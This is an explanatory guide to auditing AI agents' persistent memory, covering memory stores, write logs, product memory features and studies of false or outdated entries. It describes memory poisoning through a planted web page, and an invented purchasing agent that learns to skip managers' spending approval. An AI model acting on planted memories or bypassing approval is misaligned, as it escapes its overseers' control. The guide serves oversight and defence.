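# Auditing an AI agent's memory for human oversight

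## What agents remember and what a memory audit looks for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using the result of each action, such as a web search, a file edit or a purchase, to choose the next. Agent memory is the information the program keeps after a session ends and can use in later sessions. In a memory audit, an overseer inspects that information to learn what the agent treats as true, where it came from, and whether it will lead the agent to do things nobody asked for. The overseer may be the agent's user, the company that operates it, its developer or an outside auditor.

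Memory is a promising thing to audit because people can control it more tightly than most of what an agent knows. An agent with internet access can find almost any public fact and pick up skills from examples, but its own history is not on the internet. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that information about an agent's past is therefore the easiest kind to keep from it, if people store and manage that information separately from the model.

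### Why a model forgets, and the memory loop

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after release. Whatever the user and agent exchange influences the answers only while it is in the context window. When the session ends, the program clears that text, and the model retains nothing from it because the weights haven't changed.

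Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, borrows Anthropic's comparison of an agent without lasting memory to a software team working in shifts, where each newcomer knows nothing of the previous shift. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, instead compares it to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which two fields on a form people keep swapping, however often a colleague pointed it out.

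The reset has one advantage, which Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*. If nothing carries over, a designer can reason about safety one session at a time, because a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough. Once information persists, something from months ago can influence the next action, or even authorise it, so checking the current prompt is no longer enough.

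Developers add memory from outside the model. The agent writes entries into a memory store, such as a folder of text files or a database. When a new request arrives, a retrieval step selects some entries, and the model reads them together with the request, much as if the user had pasted them in. Let M be the store, w what the agent writes, x the request, R the retrieval step, y the answer or action, and t the number of the session:

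Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + wₜ

yₜ = model(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

In words, the new store is the old store plus what the agent wrote, and the model produces the answer from the request and the retrieved entries. "Plus" is a simplification, because an update can also remove entries. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the update into a formation step, which extracts candidate entries from the session, and an evolution step, which merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless.

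The model does not depend on t, since its weights are the same in session 1 and session 100. Everything the agent has picked up since release is therefore in M and affects its behaviour only through R. Auditing memory is appealing because an overseer who can read the store can see what has changed. But the agent's new entries depend on its recent actions, which depended on entries it wrote earlier. A false entry can lead to actions that generate further entries agreeing with it, and these stay in the store after someone deletes the original.

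Claude Code, a coding agent, runs this loop on plain text files. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session starts with a fresh context window, and the agent saves notes about the user's preferences, corrections it has received, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. An index file lists the notes. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent decides when to open the detailed notes. Users can read, edit or delete any note. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note may remain after the only record of the conversation it came from is gone.

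Consumer chatbots now offer something similar. In November 2026, Campbell reported in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (2026) that Google had begun letting users view and edit its assistant's memories of them.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. An office uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent compares suppliers on the web, places orders, and is supposed to wait for a manager's approval before it spends money. Its memory file contains, among many other entries:

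- "Norden ships in two days"
- "This office always buys toner from Brightline"
- "Orders go faster when I don't wait for approval"

The Norden entry was true when the agent wrote it but is now false because the supplier has become slower. The Brightline entry came from a web page where someone had put text that led the agent to save the sentence as a fact about the office. The approval entry is a lesson the agent drew from its own orders, and it is turning into an aim.

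### Where memory lives

The purchasing agent keeps its memory as text, which is the easiest case for an overseer. The same piece of information could live elsewhere.

| Where it lives | What "Norden ships in two days" becomes | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The sentence itself, in a file or database | Read it, correct it, delete it |
| Vectors | A long list of numbers that encodes the sentence's meaning | Read the sentence if the system kept it beside the numbers; otherwise, very little directly |
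| Hidden model state | Intermediate numbers that the model computed while processing the sentence | Delete the saved state, but not read it |
| Weights | A slightly stronger tendency to pick Norden for urgent orders | Test the behaviour; there is no entry to open |

A person can read and understand text memory directly, while hidden state and weights are opaque. Vectors fall in between. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the system converts every entry and each request into vectors in the same way, finds the stored vectors closest to the request's, and gives the model the original passages. An overseer can still read those passages, because the vectors serve only as an index, but cannot easily see why the search picked one passage over another. Hidden state normally vanishes when a request or session ends,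 so it counts as agent memory only where a system saves it for later use.

Most production systems combine several of these forms, according to *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for dividing memory work among specialised sub-agents, so an audit of the text alone can miss part of what an agent remembers. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates memory outside the model as the strongest on provenance (the record of where an entry came from), permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model as the weakest on auditability and deletion. People can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, but learning that changes the weights alters the model's computation itself and takes different methods to audit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

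Entries also differ in how directly they record events. Raw memory is a stored record of events, such as a transcript or a log of actions. Condensed memory is a summary, lesson or fact that a model has drawn from raw records. For example, a model might condense a dozen dated delivery logs into "Norden ships in two days". That sentence is quicker to read, but it omits the dates, so a reader can't tell whether it still holds. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general drawback of compression, which can remove the conditions under which a lesson still applies.

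Condensing an agent's experience into notes can worsen its performance, even when the source material is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave the model correct solutions to those puzzles and had it rewrite its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it condensed all the solutions in a single update instead, it still solved 100%. Because the solutions were the same in both cases, the repeated rewriting caused the drop. Overseers may only have time to read the condensed entries, but they need the raw records to check whether those entries are right.

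### Mistaken beliefs, manipulated beliefs and undesirable goals

A memory audit looks for three things: mistaken beliefs, manipulated beliefs and undesirable goals. The purchasing agent's file holds one of each.

An agent's beliefs can become wrong when the world changes, as with Norden. Outdated entries can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which an agent that only ever added entries scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Other entries are wrong from the start. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes how a model may join remarks from separate turns of a conversation, drop a qualification, or record a connection that nobody made. The error then keeps influencing the agent after the conversation has left its context. Such errors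 can be common. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed past conversations through two personal agents and then examined their long-term storage. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% appeared as confirmed information.

A manipulated belief is one that somebody else caused the agent to store, through an attack called memory poisoning. Ding and colleagues explain that the attack is especially dangerous because an entry planted during one ordinary session can take effect much later, when the attacker has left and nothing in the current prompt looks suspicious. The Brightline entry can also become accurate because the agent acts on it. After six months, the order history will show that the office does buy its toner from Brightline, so an overseer who checks the entry against the records will find no error.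 Only the entry's source, a web page, will show that it was planted.

The approval entry would pass both of those checks, because orders probably do go faster without the wait and the agent learned this from its own work. The problem is that the entry leads the agent to treat a safeguard as an obstacle. Herd gives a more abstract example of a new belief that in effect changes an agent's goals. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude, and store, that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Its values would keep their wording but apply quite differently. Goals may also come from other agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists shared memory banks, where one copy of a model can absorb what another has written, among the ways goals and values might change after release.

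Here, a belief is a stored statement or disposition that the agent acts on as if it were true, and a goal is one that steers its choices towards some result. Neither term implies that the agent is convinced of anything or wants anything in the way a person does. Han and colleagues likewise treat terms from human memory research as a vocabulary for design, and caution against reading them as evidence that a model's memory works like a person's. DeChant finds a precedent in animal research, where biologists have credited scrub jays with memory of what food they hid, where and when, based on the birds' behaviour and without settling what the birds experience. By these definitions, a stored sentence that never affects an action is not yet a belief, and a habit of skipping approval counts as a goal even if no entry expresses it as one.

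### When reading memory reveals what an agent will do

Reading the store lets an overseer foresee the agent's behaviour only if the overseer sees all of the memory and understands it, the agent acts on it, and someone looks in time.

An auditor can't see everything an agent remembers by opening one file. Anthropic notes that Claude Code keeps memory on one machine, and that a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) can have its own memory directory. Ding and colleagues extend the scope to unfinished tasks, saved credentials, permissions and the triggers that start an agent, most of which people wouldn't call memories. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, points out that when users can view a memory store at all, they see its contents at one moment, not what the system discarded or reinforced. If the purchasing agent removed the entry "Always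 ask the manager first" last week, today's file would merely look incomplete. An auditor would need a write log, the history of every addition, change and deletion, to discover the removal. Even a complete store doesn't include the model's weights. A model whose training favoured speed over permission might skip the approval step without any memory entry prompting it to.

Human readability is one of DeChant's four principles for safe memory. He allows both records that people can read directly, such as natural language or video, and records they can understand only through a summary or by questioning the system. In the second case, the overseer depends on the accuracy of the summary or answers. Even plain English can be misunderstood. A busy manager could easily mistake "Orders go faster when I don't wait for approval" for a remark about delivery times.

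The evidence is mixed on whether agents act on what is in their memory. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied experience faithfulness, which is how far an agent's behaviour depends on the content of the memory it receives, by altering that memory and measuring the effect on performance. Scrambling or replacing raw records greatly reduced performance on most tasks. Corrupting condensed lessons, or swapping them for irrelevant ones, usually made little difference. In one system that stored only condensed lessons, removing them lowered success at web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless characters barely did. The agent seems to have gained something from having a block of text there, but little from what the text said.

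Condensed entries may still be harmful. The researchers partly attribute their finding to the vagueness of the lessons, and an entry such as "This office always buys toner from Brightline" is specific. The finding is at least as worrying for entries that would reassure an overseer, such as "Always ask the manager first". Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so such a line may or may not influence the agent. An overseer who finds it knows what the agent might read, but still has to test what the agent does.

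An audit's usefulness also depends on its timing. A planted entry may go unused for weeks, which makes memory poisoning hard to trace but gives the overseer a chance to find the entry first. It may also take effect in the next session, minutes later. If the manager reads the purchasing agent's file on Friday, it will be too late to stop Tuesday's toner order, but the Brightline entry will explain that order, and deleting the entry may prevent the next one.

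## Listing every place the agent's memory is kept

An audit starts with a list of every place through which one session can influence a later one. For each place, the auditor notes who can read it and who can change it. Write access deserves as much attention as read access, because anyone who can add an entry, including the agent itself, can influence later sessions.

Few systems keep all of an agent's memory in one place. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), a draft proposal for a common design, describes memory as scattered across model providers' features, application databases, session histories, loose files and search indexes. The inventory for the invented purchasing agent might look like this. The last two columns give a typical arrangement, which varies by product.

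| Place | Example | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | "Norden ships in two days" | The user or operator | The agent and the user; indirectly, anyone whose text leads the agent to save something |
| Automatic summaries of past chats | "The manager cares about fast delivery" | The user, often only in part; the provider | A background process; the user, by asking for corrections |
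| Instruction files | "Ask the manager before spending money" | Anyone with access to the settings or project folder | The people who maintain them; the agent too, if it has permission |
| Shared team stores | "Brightline gives the company a discount" | Every agent and person with access | Administrators and any agent with write permission |
| Search indexes | Vectors for two years of delivery notes | The developer or operator, rarely the user | The program that builds the index |
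| Files left in the workspace | A spreadsheet of supplier scores, a half-finished order | Anyone with access to the folder | The agent, its subagents, colleagues and other programs |

Instruction files are easy to leave off the list because people write them. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as separate from memory but includes both among the sources that can shape an answer. An auditor should check whether the agent can edit these files. If the program loads a file at the start of every session, any line the agent adds to it will reach the model each time, whereas an ordinary memory entry reaches the model only when it is retrieved.

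When agents share memory stores, the auditor needs to know each agent's permissions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service for running agents, and gives an example in which agents can only read an organisation-wide store but can read and write to stores for individual users. With this setup, a web page that fools one purchasing agent can corrupt one user's memories but not the memories that everyone shares.

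Search indexes and workspace files can preserve information after someone has corrected the entry it came from. Infantado and Leroux treat an index as derived data, which software can rebuild from the entries, and point out that deleting a vector does not delete the entry behind it. Conversely, Ding and colleagues note that nothing in current agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy. The purchasing agent's spreadsheet is such a copy. If it ranks Norden first for speed, the agent may keep choosing Norden after the manager has fixed the note.

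If an assistant connects to other services, the inventory has to include them too. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail. Google tells Gemini users who want to remove a detail that came from a connected app to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app, because Gemini might otherwise find it again in the chats or the app. The inventory should also include features that are currently off. According to OpenAI, turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

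### Summary view, store and write log

After finding a memory feature, the auditor needs to establish whether its interface displays a summary, the store or the write log, which are easy to confuse. The summary is a description of the agent's memory that the product generates for its user. The store holds the entries themselves, and the write log holds their history. For the purchasing agent, the summary might read "You use Norden for urgent orders". The store would contain the sentence about two-day shipping, and the log would show the session in which the agent wrote it.

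Products in late 2026 differ in which of the three they expose:

| Product | Summary view | Store | Write log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory summary | Individual saved memories, where the account offers them; no full list of what the system draws from past chats | Version history for saved memories on some plans |
| Gemini | Memory summary, sorted by topic | No complete list of individual items | A history of changes to the memory |
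| Claude Code | An index of the notes | The notes themselves, as text files | None in the files; old session transcripts help until the program deletes them |
| Claude Managed Agents | Developers read the files instead | Files that developers can export | Audit log showing the agent and session behind each memory |

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT memory system that, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, updates memories in the background from past chats and gives the user a summary page to review. OpenAI says this summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. Users can highlight a passage and correct it, or select "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to a detail but leaves the original chat or file in place.

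Some users dislike the change. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user says they relied on the older list of saved memories to configure the assistant, not for casual personalisation. An auditor has a similar reason to prefer the list. They can check twenty separate entries one by one and notice if only nineteen remain a month later. A paragraph that software keeps rewriting has no fixed items to check or count. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the list.

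ChatGPT also shows sources beneath some replies, such as a past chat or email that contributed. These help with a single answer, but OpenAI warns that they may not include every factor. Google's equivalent, the label "Your saved info", sometimes appears on a reply by mistake, according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

Gemini's memory summary groups details under headings such as work, relationships and interests (Campbell, 18 November 2026). *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can check a history of changes, which Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* also mentions. Neither article describes a record of details that Gemini dropped on its own. Keverenge, using a free account outside the United States, where Google did not officially offer the page, could open it in a browser but not in the mobile app. An auditor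 who checks only the app could wrongly conclude that the feature is missing.

The text on Gemini's page is newly generated from the memory. When Ellis (2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*) told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, the summary gave this in English. A separate page for things users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember was still unfinished in late October, according to Oberoi (2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*).

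Asking the assistant what it remembers cannot replace any of these interfaces. Ellis found Gemini's answers inconsistent and often incomplete. The model can report only the entries that retrieval supplied, and it may describe even those wrongly.

Claude Code stores its memory directly in a folder of notes. The folder normally keeps no earlier versions, so the user would have to put it under version control, as programmers do with code, to get a proper log.

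Of the four products, Claude Managed Agents helps an auditor most. Anthropic states that the audit log tracks all changes and that developers can trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it and return to an earlier version. They can also redact content from the history, which is necessary when a log contains, say, a customer's medical details, but an auditor should ask who can redact content and whether the log shows that it happened. Infantado and Leroux's proposal forbids silent changes to the log and allows an empty marker to replace erased content.

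### A store that looked healthy

An auditor who reads the memory store but not its log can miss a complete breakdown of the memory system. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, for example, researchers at a Japanese IT company audited Lita, a chat companion they had built. Nine colleagues used Lita on Slack for about a month. Lita's lasting memory had three layers: facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing.

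The researchers used Lita's description of itself, the users' ratings of that description, the write logs and the program's source code. For each thing Lita claimed about itself, they worked out what evidence would settle the claim and where to find it. They then marked the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and gave a reason for each unresolved claim. They needed both the users' impressions and the code to find claims that people accepted although the mechanism behind them had never run.

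The facts layer worked. Lita saved 253 facts, all of them survived, and it used 39 of them more than once. The other two layers were supposed to accumulate knowledge by comparing each new observation with the existing ones. Each entry started with a confidence score of 0.3. A match would add 0.1 to the older entry's score, and a contradiction would subtract 0.15. The comparison never worked because the program split entries into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word. All 402 observations about users and 184 entries about Lita itself stayed at 0.3.

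The fault also affected which observations the program discarded. Its model of each user had room for three observations in each of four categories, and when a category was full, the program was meant to drop the least certain one. Because every observation had the same certainty score, it dropped the oldest instead. By the end it had discarded 73.6% of its observations about users. It kept 12 of the 61 about the most talkative person and 10 of the 15 about the quietest. The fault doesn't account for all of this loss, because a model limited to twelve observations can't hold 61 separate ones. But a working system would have combined repeated observations and kept those with the most support.

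The users' ratings gave little sign of this. Lita scored 66.7% of the scale's range for remembering earlier conversations, where 50% is the midpoint, and that rating was fair because it concerned the layer that worked. It scored exactly 50% for understanding the user's interests, which depended on the broken layer. The researchers explain that users notice when an agent recalls something, and sometimes when it fails to, but don't experience the loss of hundreds of discarded observations. Users were more sceptical about the relationship itself, with only one of the nine agreeing that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations.

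The audit supported Lita's claim to remember past talks but contradicted the idea that the other two layers had built up knowledge as designed. It did not settle whether Lita understood its users in some other way, because the quarter of the observations that survived still reached the model. To see what a repair would have changed, the researchers also reran the history of Lita's entries about itself with a working comparison. The result depended on what counted as a match. An AI judge looking for the same specific discovery would have merged 0.5% of entries, while one asking whether an entry added anything new about Lita would have merged 25.5%. Two people who applied the second criterion to a sample agreed barely more often than chance, so the study could not establish whether a repair would have been enough.

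The questionnaire covered only nine colleagues at one company, so it can't show how users in general judge an agent's memory. It was also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare each person's rating with what Lita had kept about them. The evidence about the mechanism is much stronger, because it comes from complete logs and the code. The fault went unnoticed for a long time, even though users could list what Lita remembered about them at any time. In April, one of the researchers exported the whole store of Lita's entries about itself and had another model summarise its themes for the questionnaire. Nobody discovered until four months later that this store had never accumulated anything, although about thirty lines of the write log were enough to show it.

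An auditor should also ask how many entries the system wrote, merged and deleted, and what share survived, because a store's contents don't show whether the mechanism behind them worked. An auditor who saw zero merges after hundreds of writes would have found Lita's fault in minutes.

### Records that nobody kept

An operator can produce those counts only if the system logged its writes. Many systems don't log them, and researchers have not pushed for it. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent memory and found that they focus far more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, which includes auditing, deletion and recovery. The survey covers a large selection of the field's work, but not all of it. An accompanying pilot test illustrates which details current memory software fails to expose, though governance needs them.

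Suppose the manager asks in December why the agent chose Norden in June. In the notation of the memory loop, the June answer depended on R(Mₜ, xₜ), the entries that retrieval selected from the store as it was then. With a complete write log, an auditor can recover Mₜ by starting from the original store and applying each change up to June. Without one, the auditor cannot tell from the December store alone whether the agent relied on the Norden note, on a supplier's advertisement that it has since deleted, or on no memory at all.

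Even the write log doesn't record which entries the model received for that order. Rerunning retrieval in December may return different entries if the index has changed. Asking the agent doesn't help either, since its answer will draw on what it has stored by December and may be plausible but wrong. An auditor therefore needs a record of reads as well as writes, made when the agent acted.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes records that link a decision to the evidence supporting it from records that trace the steps that produced it. Different runs can leave the same links to evidence, so those links alone are not enough to reconstruct what the agent did. A false memory may cause an action without being evidence for it. If the agent ordered from Brightline because of the planted entry, and a later report cites Brightline's low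 prices, the prices may justify the order even though they didn't cause it.

Infantado and Leroux suggest saving each memory with its source, the person or agent who recorded it, the activity that generated it, the supporting evidence, any earlier memory a model derived it from, and the times when the information was observed and recorded. These two times can differ by months. An agent might write "Norden ships in two days" in June from a delivery note dated January, and an auditor who saw only the June date would think the information was recent.

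Records can also be false if the agent or an intruder can alter them. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report tamper-evident records, in which any later change would show, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. They collected works by following citations from an initial fifteen, so they may have missed some. An auditor needs to know whether the agent can write to its own log, because if it can, the log is another store to include in the inventory.

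### A completeness test

Even a careful inventory may miss a store. An auditor can find a missed store by changing a harmless fact everywhere it is known to be kept and checking whether the old version reappears.

1. Pick a trivial fact that the agent already remembers and could not easily guess, such as "the office uses green folders".
2. Search every place in the inventory for it, and replace it with a different colour in each: blue in the saved entries, yellow in the team store, grey in the spreadsheet.
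3. Start a new session and ask what colour of folder the office uses. Then give the agent a task that depends on the answer, such as drafting an order for more folders.
4. Ask the same question in a session without memory. ChatGPT offers this as a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting.
5. Repeat after a few days, then restore the original fact.

If the auditor changes a saved fact from "green" to "blue" and the agent answers "blue", it is using the saved entries. If it answers "green" and a session without memory doesn't, the old fact is still stored somewhere, and the auditor should look for a forgotten summary, an outdated index or a connected mailbox. Changing the fact works better than deleting it, because an agent that answers "I don't know" after a deletion may have lost the fact or may have failed to retrieve it.

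The repeat in the fifth step allows for delays. Google warns that deleting data in a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later, and OpenAI also notes that deletions take time to spread. If the agent still gives an old answer on the first day, the deletion may just not have taken effect yet.

After Ellis removed the fact about her cats from Gemini's summary, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats she had, but its answers still showed that she had changed something about cats. Some record of the edit was evidently reaching the model. An auditor should also ask whether anything about the folders has changed recently.

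A clean result does not prove that the inventory is complete, since the agent may consult some stores only for certain kinds of task. A purchasing agent might open its supplier spreadsheet when it places an order but not when it answers a question, so the third step includes both kinds of task. The test can also add to the agent's memory and affect later results. If the agent saves "the office uses blue folders" after the first question, its second answer may come from that new entry, so the auditor should check the write log between questions and remove anything the test has added.

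## Checking whether stored memories are true

Once the inventory is complete, an auditor can check individual entries. Many false entries are routine notes that the model made from truthful statements by the user, with no attacker involved.

### How honest processing produces false entries

The purchasing agent wrote "Norden ships in two days" after reading a stack of delivery notes. The entry was true at the time and later went out of date, but the same sentence could have been false from the start.

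| Error | What the delivery notes might contain | What is wrong with "Norden ships in two days" |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Two days for orders placed before noon, four for later ones | The condition is missing |
| Over-generalising | Two days for paper, the only thing the office had bought there | It also covers printers and chairs |
| Merging | Two days from Nordan, a different firm, and five from Norden | One firm's speed is attached to another |
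| Expiry | Two days until March, six days since | It was true until March |

All four errors produce the same words, so nobody can detect them by reading the entry alone.

Memory software makes similar mistakes with ordinary conversations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on simulated conversations of more than a thousand turns per user. In one example, a user said a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system stored "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly recalled that the user's friends were Linda and Mark. The user replied with the right names, Linda and Joseph, but the system saved the assistant's mistake, Mark, as a memory about the user.

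A model may also add facts that nobody supplied. *StaleBench* (2026) tested software that updates a memory store as new statements arrive. When the model GLM-4.6 wrote the memories, about a quarter of the top-ranked ones named years after 2020, because the model had filled in careers from its general knowledge. For example, the entry for a rider named Sagan listed a team that the supplied statements never mentioned. He did ride for that team, so the entry was true but had no source. The Norden entry, by contrast, has a sound source but is no longer true. An auditor therefore has to check support and truth separately.

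These errors are hard to trace from the agent's answers. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 467 wrong answers from a small assistant that remembers text and images. By replacing each stage's output with a correct version and checking whether the answer became correct, they traced 394 of the failures to a particular stage. Of these, 62% began before the model started answering: 34% in retrieving memories, 18% in writing them and 10% in updating them. In one case, the assistant had labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asked for frangipani photos, it returned the wallflower and cited the faulty record as evidence, so an auditor who checked only whether the answer matched the record would have missed the error.

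### Four checks for each entry

1. **Find the source.** Identify the session, document or person that the entry came from. Anthropic's log for Managed Agents, for example, identifies the session. If no source turns up, mark the entry as unverified, which is different from false.
2. **Ask whether the source supports the whole entry.** Split the entry into separate claims, including any cause, date or condition, and look for evidence of each.
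3. **Ask whether it still holds.** Compare it with the most recent evidence, preferably from outside the agent's memory.
4. **Look for entries that contradict it.** Search every store by subject, because two conflicting entries may share few words.

For the Norden entry, the auditor's first check finds delivery notes from January to March. They record two-day deliveries for many kinds of goods, so the entry passes the second check. It fails the third because the latest notes show six days. On the fourth, the auditor might find "Allow a week for Norden" in the shared team store. That contradiction alone would suggest an error without showing which entry was wrong, but the recent delivery notes show that the team's entry is right.

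If the agent lacks a fact it should have, the auditor can search the current entries, then their earlier versions, then the original conversation, as Jiang and colleagues do. If an earlier version held the fact, an update lost it. If only the conversation holds it, the agent never wrote it down correctly.

### Testing whether the source supports the entry

DerivAudit, the audit framework in *Memory Is a Derivation*, gives the second check an exact definition. An entry counts as supported if the conversation history available when the agent wrote it supports everything the entry asserts. Later conversations don't count. Nor do other memory entries, since they came from the same history and add no independent evidence. If O(m) is the set of claims in an entry m, and E is the evidence from that history, then:

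supported(m, E) = 1 if E supports every claim in O(m), and 0 otherwise

A memory such as "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved there, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move.

The researchers, from New York University, applied this definition to 400 unedited entries that two memory-writing programs drew from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. They first judged each entry using only the passages the program cited for it, then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found elsewhere in the earlier history. Two instances of a language model labelled every claim, and a third judge settled disagreements without knowing which instance gave which label. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the labels.

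The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51% of the HaluMem entries. A keyword search of the wider history found support for about 60% of those entries. An auditor who relied only on citations would have rejected more than a quarter of all entries even though the history supported them. The search left 17 to 21% of all entries unsupported, but it can miss evidence, so the true share may be slightly lower.

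The unsupported entries included several kinds of error:

- **A plan became a fact.** A user hoped to establish a sports academy. The entry described her as "actively building" it.
- **A detail moved to the wrong subject.** Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for four months. The entry gave him four months of violin.
- **The entry invented a connection.** Sam was learning to draw and was frustrated with a new phone. The entry made him frustrated with his drawing.
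- **A continuing event became a new one.** Calvin had arranged to continue a collaboration, which the entry called new.

Calvin's violin entry passed when the judges saw only the passages it cited, but the wider history directly contradicted it. Such contradictions were unusual. In one part of the audit, only four of 631 claims had a final label of "contradicted". Unsupported entries usually went beyond the history without conflicting with it, so an auditor who looks only for contradictions will miss most of them.

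Checking every entry by hand would take a long time, so a developer might prefer to have a model approve each one before the agent saves it. The researchers tested this on 391 entries whose status they had already determined, 78 of which were unsupported or contradicted. The table shows the share of those 78 that each model wrongly accepted.

| Model | Cited passages only | With wider history | With wider history and a list of claims |
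|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The wider history helped the models keep valid entries but did not reliably help them reject invalid ones. They were easily misled when the separate pieces of an invalid entry were plausible. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 65 to 88% of invalid entries when the history contained such pieces, depending on how the researchers asked the question. It accepted at most 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced them.

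Longer checklists can make models reject valid entries. When the models also had to confirm four more claims, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed. Stronger models may do better, but an overseer should test a model on entries with known answers before trusting its approvals. In the meantime, software can still find the relevant passages for a person to judge.

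Deleting a valid entry can do as much damage as keeping a false one. On questions designed to depend on a particular entry, distorting the entry raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with the correct version, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

### Testing whether the entry still holds

An expired entry can pass DerivAudit because the history supported it when the agent wrote it. Ding and colleagues point out that nothing marks such an entry as expired, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because retrieval ranks it higher.

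The scores of 0.21 and 0.31 that Bronsdon reported come from an experiment in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each task. Partway through, the correct tool changed without notice. The agent with append-only memory, which never retires an entry, kept retrieving its record of the old tool and so did worse than the agent with no memory. The gap was almost the same when the agent worked on real files (0.203 against 0.298), and much larger when user preferences changed instead of tools (0.138 against 0.837).

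The researchers also derive a condition under which append-only memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval returns an outdated entry, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does net harm when:

ξη > b

Suppose retrieval returns the Norden entry for 80% of urgent orders and the agent follows it half the time. The entry then spoils 40% of urgent orders. Unless the rest of the memory improves more than 40% of urgent orders, the agent would do better without memory.

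The tool and preference experiments used a fixed program in place of a language model, so they don't show how often a real agent would follow an outdated entry. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence on this. It tested models on the same 74 questions under two conditions, with equal amounts of text in memory. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly in one condition but only 33 in the other, where it saw outdated facts. It gave the outdated value for all 41 questions it got wrong. The newer Qwen3 lost only nine correct answers.

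An auditor can't assume that the memory software has already removed expired entries. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) compared several widely used systems on two benchmarks. Mem0, Zep and A-MEM scored between 72.7 and 76.6 out of 100 for detecting outdated entries on the first benchmark. On the second, which measures whether a system settles on the current state, they scored between 6.5 and 10.8, compared with 55.7 for a model that read the full history.

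Old and new entries often remain in memory together. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents that retrieved both sometimes averaged the two values, sometimes asked the user, and sometimes used the old one, because the entries had no dates or sources to help them choose. The paper recommends overwriting facts that get revised, such as addresses and schedules. Overwriting makes retrieval cleaner but destroys evidence that an auditor needs, unless a write log keeps the old value. The method in *TEPA* avoids the conflict by moving a contradicted entry to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search. It scored 0.950 in the reversal experiment.

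The auditor should start with facts that change often, such as a supplier's delivery time, a price, a job title or a person's health. These need rechecking far more often than a birthday. The auditor should date each fact from when somebody last observed it, not from when the agent last rewrote the entry.

### Checking entries that the agent has rewritten many times

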